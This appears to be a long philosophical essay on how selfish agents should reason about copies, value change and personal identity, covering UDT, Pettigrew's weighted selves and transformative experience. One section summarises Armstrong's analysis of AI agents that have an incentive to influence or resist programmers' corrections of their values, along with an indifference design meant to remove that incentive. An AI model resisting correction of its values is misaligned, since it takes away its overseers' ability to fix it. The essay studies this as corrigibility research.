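Beluga thought the right answer was about 67 cents. The usual check is to ask what the agent would have committed to in advance, but these people did not exist then. Beluga first considered replacing the missing earlier self with a benevolent creator who decides what price the people will pay. This works if everyone has the same goal, because the creator can adopt it, but it fails for selfish people because their goals conflict.

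Beluga then put a gnome in each cell before the coin toss. As soon as a gnome sees a person in its cell, it takes on that person's goals and advises her. A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in, so it starts with four equally likely possibilities: either cell, with either result. On tails, a person appears in its cell for certain. On heads, a person appears in only one of the two cells. A gnome that sees a person has therefore ruled out one of the four possibilities, and two of the remaining three are tails. By its reckoning, a ticket is worth

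⅓(−x) + ⅔(1 − x) = ⅔ − x,

so it advises paying anything up to ⅔ of a dollar. The gnome existed all along, so it is just using evidence in the ordinary way. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish person to reject its advice.

The weak point is the gnome that never sees anyone, and Armstrong questioned this part in the discussion that followed. A reader replied that a gnome in an empty cell might care about nothing, or it might have the goals the missing person would have had. The difference matters for an average-minded altruist, because she would care about the other person even if she did not exist. If the gnome in the empty cell cares about nothing, the plan is worth ½ − ¾x and breaks even at a price of ⅔. If it has her goals, the plan is worth ½ − x and breaks even at ½. The reader argued that a selfish person has no stake in a world without her, so both versions of the gnome would advise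 her to pay up to ⅔.

This answer depends on what "a world without her" means. Armstrong later distinguished physical from psychological selfishness on this point. The table compares his two kinds of selfish agent with the average-minded altruist, showing what each gets if everyone buys a ticket at price x.

| Case | Chance | Average-minded altruist | Psychologically selfish | Physically selfish |
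|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is the one created | ¼ | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, and her double is created instead | ¼ | −x | −x | 0 |
| Tails, and both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | ½ − x | ½ − x | ½ − ¾x |

Armstrong's original comparison with the average-minded altruist is right for an agent who counts whoever has her mind as herself when that person is alone in the world, and Beluga's gnome argument is right for an agent who doesn't. Both arguments treat the coin the same way and use the same arithmetic. They differ on whether the loss in the second row is a loss to her, which an agent can't settle by choosing a decision theory.

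Armstrong can get either price for a selfish agent only by adding the principle that agents should decide the same way in two situations if the possible linked decisions and their payoffs are the same in both. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object, because linked decisions have no causal effect on one another. He defends the principle as a kind of deal that would benefit all selfish agents, each of whom would want the others to follow it.

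Beluga's price has an awkward consequence, which Beluga admits in the post. A person who bets like the gnome will also bet heavily on living in a very large universe. If one theory of the universe implies a million people and an equally plausible one implies a billion, she should bet on the billion at odds of a thousand to one, with no other evidence for it. Beluga did not consider this a strong objection, but many people would find the consequence hard to accept.

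### Choosing whether to have copies

Selfish agents face a further difficulty when their choice affects how many copies of them exist. *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by pallas, describes a woman who can press one of two buttons, "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates a thousand simulated copies of her, and each copy faces what looks like the same choice. The original gets $10 for pressing "sim" and $9 for pressing "not sim". A copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim", and its choice creates no further copies. They are all egoists, they will all make the same choice, and none of them knows whether she is the original.

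Whoever she is, she gets a dollar more by pressing "sim". But if she decides to press it, there are 1,001 people in her position and only one of them is the original, so she should expect

(1 × $10 + 1,000 × $2) ÷ 1,001 ≈ $2.01.

If she decides on "not sim", there are no copies. She must be the original, and she can expect $9.

One reader thought she should press "sim", at least if having the same body is what makes her the same person. Pressing it lowers what she expects to receive but makes the person who presses it better off. The reader compared pressing it to wiping the evidence for global warming from everyone's mind, which would change how likely people think a catastrophe is but not how likely it is. The reader added that if having the same mind is what counts, the simulated people have as good a claim to be her, and she should not press it.

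Another reader tried to apply timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT. A TDT agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of the computation it shares with its copies and anyone who predicts it, and it picks the output with the best consequences. The reader asked "best outcome for whom?" but could not yet answer. A January 2015 LessWrong post returned to the problem, treating this kind of selfish preference as an extension of TDT. Any such extension has to specify whether a woman who might be the original should count the original's money, the copies' money or some average, because the shared computation is the same in all three cases.

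### Letting the copies negotiate

In reply to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy proposed that copies should settle their differences by negotiating, as she thinks the successive selves of an impatient person should. She sketched a procedure for this, which she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by demanding the best result it could get, then gradually lowers its demands. Once some group of agents can guarantee one another what they are asking for, they fix their strategy, and the others keep lowering their demands. Every agent ends up with at least as much as it could have secured on its own.

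Two similar agents following this procedure cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They cooperate because they give up their highest demands at about the same rate. The two copies who can each keep one unit or give the other copy two are playing such a game, and they would end up with two units each.

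In Dai's case the procedure comes too late, because the copies already know which of them will choose. The chooser can secure one unit by keeping it, so he will reject any settlement that leaves him with less. Giving would leave him with nothing, and the other copy has nothing to offer in return. If the two had bargained before they knew who would choose, they would have agreed on a rule of giving, for the same reason that the egoist favours it in the evening. But they would then need a way to make the agreement hold afterwards, so they would have to rely on the precommitment to care about one's copies, which Kosoy also recommends.

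Impatient people often have more to gain from a shared rule than the chooser does. A man who wants to get up early faces the same choice every morning, and each morning's self benefits a little when the others get up early, so each can gain from a rule that they all keep. Copies who took turns being the chooser could also trade help with each other. But when only one copy can ever help the other, a rule of giving requires that copy to give without getting anything back. The egoist who imposed it would be deciding by himself how to weigh one copy's loss against the other's gain.

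Kosoy described haggling as unfinished work and withdrew some of her first claims about it during the discussion. She found that with three or more agents, haggling can end in a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached, even if the agents are identical and the game is symmetric. Her theory of agents lets them care only about their own observations. But when several copies of such an agent exist at once, each values all the copies equally, so these agents are not selfish in the way the chooser is.

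### Which agents would leave themselves alone

If the egoist adopts a new theory, he will want it to last. Demski and colleagues study when agents following two versions of UDT have no wish to modify themselves. An agent following UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. An agent following UDT 1.0 takes one observation at a time and chooses the best response to it, judged by its prior beliefs.

Demski and colleagues' result for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, which they call policy fairness. Under this assumption, how well an agent does depends on how it behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by fairness the two have the same value. So a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The researchers find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles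 everything in one step has no later decisions it needs to trust.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic, but an agent that uses it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. The experimenter tells it which attempt it is on, so the two choices respond to different observations. If the agent thinks it probably presses red on the other attempt, it will press red on this one. It would then have a motive to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

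Demski and colleagues therefore add assumptions that exclude such traps. In their most realistic theorem, the agent must know that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will do. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and that the agent correctly judges how good its later choices will be. They compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They present their proofs as sketches and call the limits on self-modification severe.

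All of these theorems assume that the agent has a single utility function, u, which can favour one copy over another. An agent with indexical values doesn't keep to one function. The egoist's function is ½r + ½b in the evening and r when he wakes in the red room. His case is fair, since what the two men receive depends only on what the chooser does. But the theorems also assume that the agent is certain its later choices will maximise u, and the egoist is certain that his won't. The theorems' conclusion fails for him too, because changing the chooser's response from keeping to giving raises the value of his evening function from 0.5 to 1. So the theorems may reassure an egoist who has already given up indexical values, but they don't show how to keep those values.

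### Reasons to keep the old theory

Even a CDT agent that understands all this may do better by staying as it is. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai imagines a population of mostly TDT or UDT agents, with a few CDT agents. No agent can tell which type another is. They meet in random pairs and play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The smallest case has two TDT agents and one CDT agent. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A TDT agent has an even chance of meeting the other TDT agent, which will make the same choice. It expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT agent defects and always meets a cooperator, so it gets 5, while the agents with the supposedly better theory average 1.5. If the CDT agent became a TDT agent, all three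 would cooperate and it would get 3, so it has no reason to change.

One reader thought this no more serious for TDT than the fact that cheating is advantageous when everyone believes you can't cheat. The CDT agent benefits because the others mistake it for one of themselves, and it would lose its advantage if they could recognise it. Kosoy compared it to a rock in a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Any sensible agent will swerve to avoid a rock, so the rock "wins", but nobody should want to reason like one. Dai replied that a CDT agent, unlike a rock, has a decision theory, and can consider replacing it with TDT and decline for what looks like a good reason.

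The example shows that a selfish agent's reason to give up CDT depends on which other agents it interacts with. But the example doesn't help the egoist on his way to the copying machine. Both copies will inherit his decision theory, so he can't arrange for a lone defector among cooperators, and in the evening he cares about both of them anyway.

In the discussion of *SUDT*, Dai suggested other reasons for staying selfish. If someone found a way for agents with conflicting preferences to cooperate fully, an agent might no longer need to change its values to get the benefits of cooperation. An agent might also worry that it may be the later, selfish version of some earlier agent, and that if agents like it prevent their selfish successors from existing, it might never have existed. This second reason will persuade only someone who already thinks a choice can bear on what happened before it,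 which a causal decision theorist denies.

A more direct defence rejects the demand for consistency over time. Supporters of UDT often argue that their agents win because they end up with more money or pleasure on average. DiGiovanni replies that the theories disagree about what winning is. If each self at each moment is a separate decision-maker, the chooser who keeps the unit has won by the only standard that applies to him. The egoist's preference for something else doesn't make the choice a failure, any more than a stranger's would. This defence is consistent, but the egoist still has a motive to change the chooser in the evening, because he too is a separate decision-maker and does better by his own standard if he makes the change.

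The last reason comes from *Where do selfish values come from?*, where Dai suggests that people might value having a decision theory that isn't too alien. How far this counts against a change depends on how much of UDT a person would have to accept. Many people find it bizarre to pay Omega because of what it would have done had a coin landed the other way. They don't find it bizarre to carry out a plan because they made it, or to keep a promise to someone who has since died. An egoist who wants to remain recognisably human could accept resolute choice towards his own copies and still refuse to pay Omega. He would give up the gains that only a full UDT agent can get, and would have to decide case by case which of his earlier plans still bind him.

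## Letting values change and weighing the interests of later selves

The pianist who prefers her garden at fifty may see nothing to correct, and she can live by her new tastes. Some philosophers defend this attitude by arguing that she only ever has reason to serve what she wants at the time. Others defend it by arguing that prudence also gives weight to what she will want later, and perhaps to what she used to want. The difference matters most when she is twenty-five and can still act for or against the interests of the gardener she may become.

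### Reasons that come only from present wants

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the first view the present-aim theory. In its simplest form, a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils her present desires. If she now wants her later life to go well, that present desire gives her a reason to provide for it, but her later desires give her no reason by themselves.

Parfit used the theory to challenge egoists. An egoist may ask why he should give up any of his own happiness for another person's. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had noticed that someone could also ask the egoist why he should give up happiness today for happiness in twenty years. The egoist can answer that both are his. But he already thinks it matters who gets a benefit, so he has to explain why it doesn't matter when they get it. *Subjective Prudential Value* (Dufner 2011) points out that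 Sidgwick still thought equal concern for every part of one's life was central to the ordinary idea of rationality.

Brian Hedden reached a similar position in 2015 with his version of time-slice rationality, the view DiGiovanni uses to defend the selfish chooser. Hedden holds that what is rational for you now depends only on your present state of mind, so the woman of fifty can give up the piano without being irrational.

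Neither theory implies that she should welcome the change beforehand, though. At twenty-five she wants to perform, and if she could easily keep herself from losing interest, her present aims would usually favour doing so, for the same reasons that other agents lock in their values. On the present-aim theory, she should act on her new values once she has them, but until then she should give her later self's interests only as much weight as she currently wants to.

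The simple theory can give too little weight to an agent's future. Suppose a man will have a severe toothache next month unless he sees a dentist today, and he doesn't care at all about next month. The simple theory gives him no reason to go. Parfit also considered a critical version, on which some patterns of concern are irrational, and its defenders could say that indifference to one's own future pain is one of them. But anyone who says this accepts that a fact about the future counts whether or not the man cares about it.

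### Counting the desires one will have

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that if someone will have a reason to do something later, he has a reason to prepare for it now. If a man will be in Italy in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian, he has a reason to start learning it now, even if he doesn't want to yet. Nagel thought that someone who denies this fails to see the present as just one moment among others in his life.

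The argument is convincing for needs the man will have whatever his ideals are. It is less convincing for later desires that he now rejects. For example, a pacifist who expects to become enthusiastic about war does not obviously have a reason to start saving for a rifle.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, tried to work out what prudence requires when someone's desires conflict over time. He first set aside conflicts that are only apparent. For example, a man ordering a large dinner wants dessert afterwards, but will be too full to enjoy it. His desire is conditional on its own persistence. He wants dessert only if he will still want it then, so he can skip it without frustrating any desire. Another man has worked all his life on a masterpiece, hoping for fame after his death, but stops caring about fame just before he dies. His earlier desire was not conditional in this way. As a young man he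 wanted the book to appear whatever he came to feel, and he would have refused to let a changed later self decide whether to publish it.

In the writer's case, Bricker's theory counts both the old desire and the new one. He also mentions a version that ignores past desires, and under that version the writer should clearly leave the manuscript in a drawer. In both versions, the prudent life is the one that best satisfies the person's desires over time. Bricker does not claim that prudence is rational, so an advocate of the present-aim theory could accept his whole analysis and still decline to follow it.

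He combines the desires by averaging them over the person's life. Adding them up would give bad results when lives differ in length. Suppose a dying man can live to 50, or to 51 with a final year of suffering. At every age, he rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. With one rating counted for each year, the longer life totals 5,100 (51 × 100) and the shorter one 5,050 (50 × 101), so the sum favours the longer life even though the man always prefers the shorter one. The average favours the shorter life, by 101 to 100.

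The person's choices also affect which desires he will have. Bricker imagines a would-be philosopher who must choose between his only academic job offer, in rural Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. He dislikes the country and would go on disliking it if he stayed in New York. If he moved, he would soon come to love it, and he would be more satisfied than he would have been as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks he should move. The taxi driver's low opinion of Wyoming doesn't count against living there, because the man would keep that opinion only if he stayed in New York.

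Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) draws the same lesson from a less happy case, in which you will wish you were single if you marry and wish you were married if you don't. Suppose that if you were married you would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8, while if you were single you would rate single life at 3 and marriage at 7. Bykvist holds that how you would feel about a life you don't lead is irrelevant. That leaves 6 for marriage and 3 for single life, so you should marry, even though you will then wish you were single.

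### A weighted average of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) turns this into a general method for making decisions. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes his solution as treating himself as a collective of selves with different values.

To assess an act, the agent lists the states of the world that might result, including what she would value at each time in each state. If Uᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i gives to living in state s, and αᵢ is the weight of that self, the act a is worth

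V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s, if she does a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)].

The weights within each state add up to 1, and the selves may be past, present or future.

The agent averages her selves' utilities but takes the probabilities only from her present beliefs. Pettigrew argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if she uses the best evidence she has now. They share no such aim for their utilities, so a later self could complain if she ignored what it wanted.

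Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She slightly prefers conformity to independence, and would find police work too restrictive as she is now. She currently rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, and if she joins the police, she will come to rate police work at 10. Pettigrew assumes that conservation work would leave her values unchanged. If she gives a weight of α to her present self, 1 − α to her later self and nothing to her past selves, she should join the police if 3α + 10(1 − α) is more than 5, that is, if α is below 5/7.

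Suppose instead that she would come to prefer whichever job she took. As a police officer, she would rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1. As a conservation officer, she would rate conservation at 8 and police work at 1. Suppose also that at eighteen she longed to join the police, and rated police work at 8 and conservation at 2.

| Weight on past, present and later self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
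|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 4.75 | 5.75 | Conservation |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Equal |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 8.25 | 7.25 | Police |
| 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 8 | Police |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.4 | 5 | Police |

Without the past self, police work is worth 10 − 7α and conservation 8 − 3α, so Aneri should join the police only if she gives her later self more weight than her present one. In the last row, her present self has three times the weight of her later self, as in the second row, but giving a fifth of the total weight to her eighteen-year-old self changes the answer.

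### The case for averaging

Pettigrew's argument for using an average starts from the idea that a compromise should be no further from anyone's views than necessary. His example is three friends who rate an evening at the cinema and an evening of darts.

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
| First proposed compromise | 6 | 1 |
| Second proposed compromise | 6 | 4 |

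Nobody should accept the first compromise, because the second is closer to all three friends' ratings. Each friend's ratings can be plotted as a point on a graph, with cinema on one axis and darts on the other. These points form the corners of a triangle, and the weighted averages of the ratings are the points inside it or on its edges. Any point outside the triangle is farther from every friend's ratings than some other point is, but from a point inside it or on its edges, moving closer to one friend's ratings always means moving away from another's. Pettigrew applies the same theorem to the selves of a single person.

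The theorem depends on how one measures distance. Pettigrew uses ordinary straight-line distance and derives it from five conditions that a measure of disagreement should meet. A critic could reject one of these conditions, but a more important limit is that a weight of 1 on the present self and 0 on every other self is also a weighted average. The theorem therefore allows the present-aim theory as an extreme case, shown in the top row of Aneri's table. Pettigrew gives her a good reason to combine her selves' wishes by weighted averaging rather than in some stranger way, but the theorem doesn't require her to give her later self any weight.

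### Putting the selves on one scale

The method makes sense only if a 10 from the future officer means the same as a 10 from Aneri now. But the units of a utility function are arbitrary, as the pianist found when she compared the piano with the garden. Pettigrew compares the problem to calculating the Earth's average temperature from northern readings in Celsius and southern ones in Fahrenheit.

One common solution is to score everybody's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew rejects this with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible outcomes. Each new horror becomes his 0, which raises the scores of the outcomes between it and his best, including eating lemon ice cream. But he doesn't value ice cream any more than he did before.

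Pettigrew instead relies on comparing differences. Aneri may be able to judge that some change in how she values an outcome is as large as the gap between two things she values now. In a simplified version, she now rates police work 3 and conservation 5, a gap of 2. She judges that her rating of police work would rise by three and a half times that gap, to 10, and that her rating of conservation would fall by twice that gap, to 1. Two such judgements fix both the zero and the unit of the later scale.

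She most needs these judgements before the change, but she could make them more reliably after it, and a mistake can matter more than the choice of weights. When either job would change her and her past self has no weight, a rating for the officer of 6 instead of 10 on the right scale would make police work worth 6 − 3α and conservation 8 − 3α. Conservation would then be better by 2 at every value of α. An advocate of averaging has to accept that some choices will depend on comparisons the agent can make only roughly.

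### How much weight each self should have

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on the weights. He suggests that people may reasonably care more about selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values, or who made sacrifices for their benefit. Dufner describes a version in which benefits in the distant future lose 20 per cent of their value because a person's links with her distant self are weak. This discount would not justify recklessness, because 100 units of later grief would still count as 80, far more than one unit of happiness now.

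Aneri has so much freedom in choosing weights that she could decide on a job first and then find weights to support it. The method still shows her what she would have to accept. If either job would change her, and she ignores her past selves, she can't join the police while claiming that her present wishes matter more than her later ones.

Some weights also recreate the inconsistency that the copied egoist faces. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give part of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Suppose he now rates the charity plan at 10 and the family plan at 4, while his retired self will rate them at 3 and 10. If he always gives his current self a weight of 0.8 and his other self 0.2, he calculates as follows:

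| When he decides | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| At retirement | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 |

Fernando has a reason to bind himself now, since he would otherwise change the plan later. He gives extra weight to his current self, which will be a different self when he retires. With equal weights, the plans would be worth 6.5 and 7 on both dates, so he would consistently favour his family. But Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires equal weights, partly because they could leave a person alienated from her own decisions. If the young Fernando cares deeply about charity, he would have to act on a preference he doesn't share.

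An agent also has to decide how much weight, if any, to give her past selves. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. A supposed counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people think he shouldn't send for one, which suggests that his old values still count. Pettigrew thinks the case shows less than this, because Bill may still be an atheist and only be tempted by fear to act against his values. In Pettigrew's variant, a woman sincerely converts before a fatal accident, and her request for a priest seems perfectly reasonable. He finds better support for counting past values in the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni may let that hope settle a close decision.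 A person could treat an earlier self who made sacrifices for her in the same way, but this looks more like gratitude than prudence, and an egoist may not feel grateful.

### Becoming someone easily satisfied

Bricker's complacency pill is similar to the drug that would leave the pianist content in an empty room. It makes anyone who takes it completely content with whatever happens. By Bricker's measure, taking the pill looks prudent, because people who take it will be far more satisfied than they would be without it.

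Bricker's theory can avoid a cruder version of the problem. Suppose a drug would make a man the slave of a wicked master and also make him prefer his actual life to every alternative. His life would still be miserable by his own standards, just less bad than anything else he could imagine. Bricker compares how well each possible life satisfies the person living it, so the slave's life scores badly. The complacent man's life would still score well, because it does satisfy him.

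Bricker considers letting all the people the man might become judge each of the possible lives. Most of them would presumably condemn the pill. He rejects the idea because, between them, these people have made every mistake the man could make, and he sees no reason to let them judge the man's prudence. He suggests instead that the pill breaks the continuity of a person's preferences so sharply that taking it amounts to suicide. That would explain why taking a single powerful pill seems imprudent. But a weak pill taken every year for thirty years might lead to the same contentment without ever causing a sharp break.

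On Pettigrew's method, giving weight to the present self offers some protection against pills that change an agent's values. Suppose a woman now rates life on the pill at −20, but would rate it at 100 after taking it. Without the pill, she would rate her life at 5 at both times. If α is the weight on her present self, she should refuse the pill when −20α + 100(1 − α) is less than 5, which requires α to be more than about 0.79. If she would instead rate life on the pill at 1,000 after taking it, α would have to be more than about 0.98. As with the pianist's post abroad, even a slight concern for later satisfaction favors taking a strong enough pill, unless the agent limits how high satisfaction can count or cares how it comes about.

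### An agent that neither resists nor seeks change

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, tries to remove these incentives altogether for AI systems that learn their values from people and may therefore try to influence what they are taught. In his deliberately absurd example, an agent is equally unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and a programmer will tell it which is right if it asks. If it judges everything by its present values, which give cakes and deaths half weight each, causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent expects only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 from asking and chooses not to.

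Armstrong's alternative is an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. Suppose it has utility function u and receives a signal to adopt v. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking the change permanently. If the change goes through, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v, if the change goes through) + E(u, if the change fails),

plus any constants left over from earlier changes, with E again standing for expected value. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain under its new values, and the third compensates it for what it would have expected under the old ones. The agent's expected utility therefore stays the same at the moment of change.

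The pianist expects 10 from staying a pianist, by her present standards (u), and 100 from becoming a gardener, by her later ones (v). After the change, her utility is v − 100 + 10, so she expects 10 whether or not she changes. She therefore can't gain by preventing the change. She also can't gain by arranging beforehand for the gardener to have a better garden, because if that raised the expected value of v to 120, the formula would subtract 120 instead of 100. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards.

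Armstrong acknowledges that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. To pay for one more piano lesson, the pianist would sell the land where she could have been happy as a gardener. She may also plan badly by her present standards. Suppose a concert this year would be worth 5 to her and one next year would be worth 6, but she will lose interest in performing this winter. Even if she knows this, Armstrong's utility function makes her plan as if the change will fail, so she waits for the better concert and never gives one.

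A selfish agent would rarely choose this design for itself. If the pianist judges by what she wants now and rates the gardener's life at 2, keeping her ambition is worth 8 to her, and becoming indifferent would stop her from defending it. If she cares about her later satisfaction, she won't want to treat the gardener's interests as worthless until the day she becomes the gardener. The compensation doesn't help either, because it is a number in a formula and makes neither the pianist nor the gardener happier. She might accept indifference if she trusted whoever was changing her values and would otherwise waste energy resisting, or if someone paid her enough. The design mainly serves a programmer who wants to be able to correct an agent's values.

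### Changes that no one can assess beforehand

All of these calculations assume that the agent can estimate how much a later self will value its life. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people often can't. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as what it is like to see red or taste a durian. Paul thinks that having a first child is such an experience for many people. She calls experiences that change a person's values personally transformative. If becoming a parent does both, someone deciding whether to have a child can't work out the value of doing so by imagining herself as a parent.

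Paul proposes that the person should instead decide whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out most of what matters to her, including whether she would enjoy it. He would have her treat her own future utility as one more uncertain fact. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. If she has no reason to think herself unusual, she can expect

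0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8,

and compare this with what she expects from life without children.

Paul replies that a person who decided this way would be alienated from her choice, because she would be relying on data about strangers instead of her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that she consults the strangers only as evidence about herself. His answer seems right, since people use the same kind of evidence when they choose a medical treatment. But the survey measures how parents feel after parenthood has changed them. Her present self might rate parenthood low, and that could still count against having a child, but the survey doesn't measure how much it should count.

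A related difficulty arises when someone else encourages the change. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a concern of L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein about governments that steer people's choices and justify this by saying that people approve. People may approve afterwards only because the choice changed their values. The pianist should be equally careful with the advice of contented gardeners, since gardening may have changed what they value.

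### How well people foresee their own drift

Some psychologists think people systematically expect too little change in themselves. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The end of history illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. They asked participants how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. This let them compare the change people predicted with the change that people ten years older remembered. Young, middle-aged and older people all said they had changed a lot but expected to change relatively little.

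The pattern also appeared in what people would pay. On average, participants would pay $129 to see their current favourite musician in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite from ten years ago perform now. The researchers concluded that people pay too much for future chances to indulge their current tastes. Most participants volunteered through the website of a French television show, according to the data record of Quoidbach and colleagues. Those in the payment study came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Neither group was a random sample of the public.

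The comparison relies on memory, which may exaggerate past change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that data on how much people had actually changed would make the effect easier to believe. Berreby reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that people can expect to change without knowing how. Suppose each of five tastes independently has a 30 per cent chance of changing in ten years. Someone making the best guess about each taste would predict no change in any of them, even though the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. On this argument, only the study of personality made a fair comparison.

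Later work that followed the same people over time found a different pattern for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri's *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) describes their study of American adults, published the year before, in which most people either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach and his colleagues had replied that the disagreement arose because that study looked at average trends and neglected individual differences. Harris and Busseri disputed this. Their evidence is better suited to measuring real change, but it concerns how satisfied people are with their lives, and someone could predict that correctly while being wrong about what will satisfy her.

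Even a modest error of this kind could change a decision. In Pettigrew's original example, only police work might change Aneri's values. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose she gives equal weight to her present and later selves. Police work is then worth 3 + 3.5p and conservation 5, so she should join the police if p is above about 0.57. Suppose 70 per cent of recruits like her become more conformist, but she puts p at 0.4 because she can't imagine changing that way. She will then choose conservation, which is the wrong job by her own method. She would do better to find out how much earlier recruits changed. She would need recruits who recorded their values before they joined, because those who rely on memory may misjudge how different they used to be.

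## Which later agent counts as oneself

Aneri can estimate from records of earlier recruits how much police work is likely to change her, but she can't learn from them whether the officer she may become would be herself in the sense that matters to a selfish person. Every response so far depends on the answer. An agent that locks in a concern for its own good has to settle whose good counts as its own. An agent that binds its later self has to know whom to bind, and one that defers to its later self has to know whose wishes to consult.

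### Descriptions and pointers

An agent can specify whom it cares about with a description, which lists features such as a birthplace, memories or tastes and picks out whoever has them. It can also use a pointer, such as "whoever runs this process", which leaves the features unspecified. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". They can be exactly alike and still fight on opposite sides. If each man replaces "my country" with his country's name, his goal stays the same, but the two are no longer alike.

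In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, Nesov used a file offset as a comparison. A file offset is a pointer of this kind, a number that tells a computer how far into a file to look. It still leads to the right data if he moves his computer to another room, but to different data on someone else's computer.

Suppose he now copies his whole disk onto a second computer. At first the number leads to the same words on both machines. Once their owners start editing, it leads to whatever text each machine now has in that place, even if the old text has been overwritten. A description works more like a search for certain words. The search finds both copies, but it finds an edited version only if its terms are loose enough.

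| Change | "Whoever runs this process" | A list of present features, including values |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Beforehand, it does not say which copy; afterwards, each copy means himself | Both copies, until their lives diverge |
| Gradual change | The later person, however different | The later person, less and less well |
| Sudden change of values | The later person | Nobody, or only a partial match |

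A description can also fit too many people. One reader of Dai's post said his definition of himself excluded most humans but still included many who had independently become similar to him. If he added traits to the definition to exclude them, it would also exclude him after a few ordinary changes. A description based on history, such as "the child born in that house on that day", still fits the agent after any later change, but the agent may be wrong about its history, like the man who trusted the clerk's register.

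A pointer can also pick out the wrong agent or leave the answer unclear. An agent carried in a backpack could point to "whoever is carrying me", but it would then serve a thief who took the bag. If an engineer stops a program, moves it to other hardware and restarts it, the pointer "this process" doesn't by itself settle whether the same process is running. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) asks what identity over time becomes when a system can modify the machinery that preserves its identity. For example, an agent might rewrite the routine it uses to identify its own process. If the new routine picked out a neighbouring process, the agent would serve that process while believing it was being selfish.

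### Continuity of mind and continuity of body

A theory of personal identity is meant to specify which later agent counts as oneself. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the two main views. On the psychological view, a later person is me if her memories, intentions and character continue mine and have the right kind of causal link to them. On the bodily view, she is me if she has the same living body, whatever has happened to her mind.

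Parfit shows how the psychological and bodily views differ with the story of a man who travels to Mars by a machine that records his body, destroys it and builds an exact replica there. The replica remembers pressing the button and even has the cut from that morning's shave. The man has travelled to Mars on the psychological view, but he has died on the bodily view. Years later he uses a new machine that makes the replica without destroying the original, so he is still in the cubicle after he presses the button. He is in much the same position as the copied egoist.

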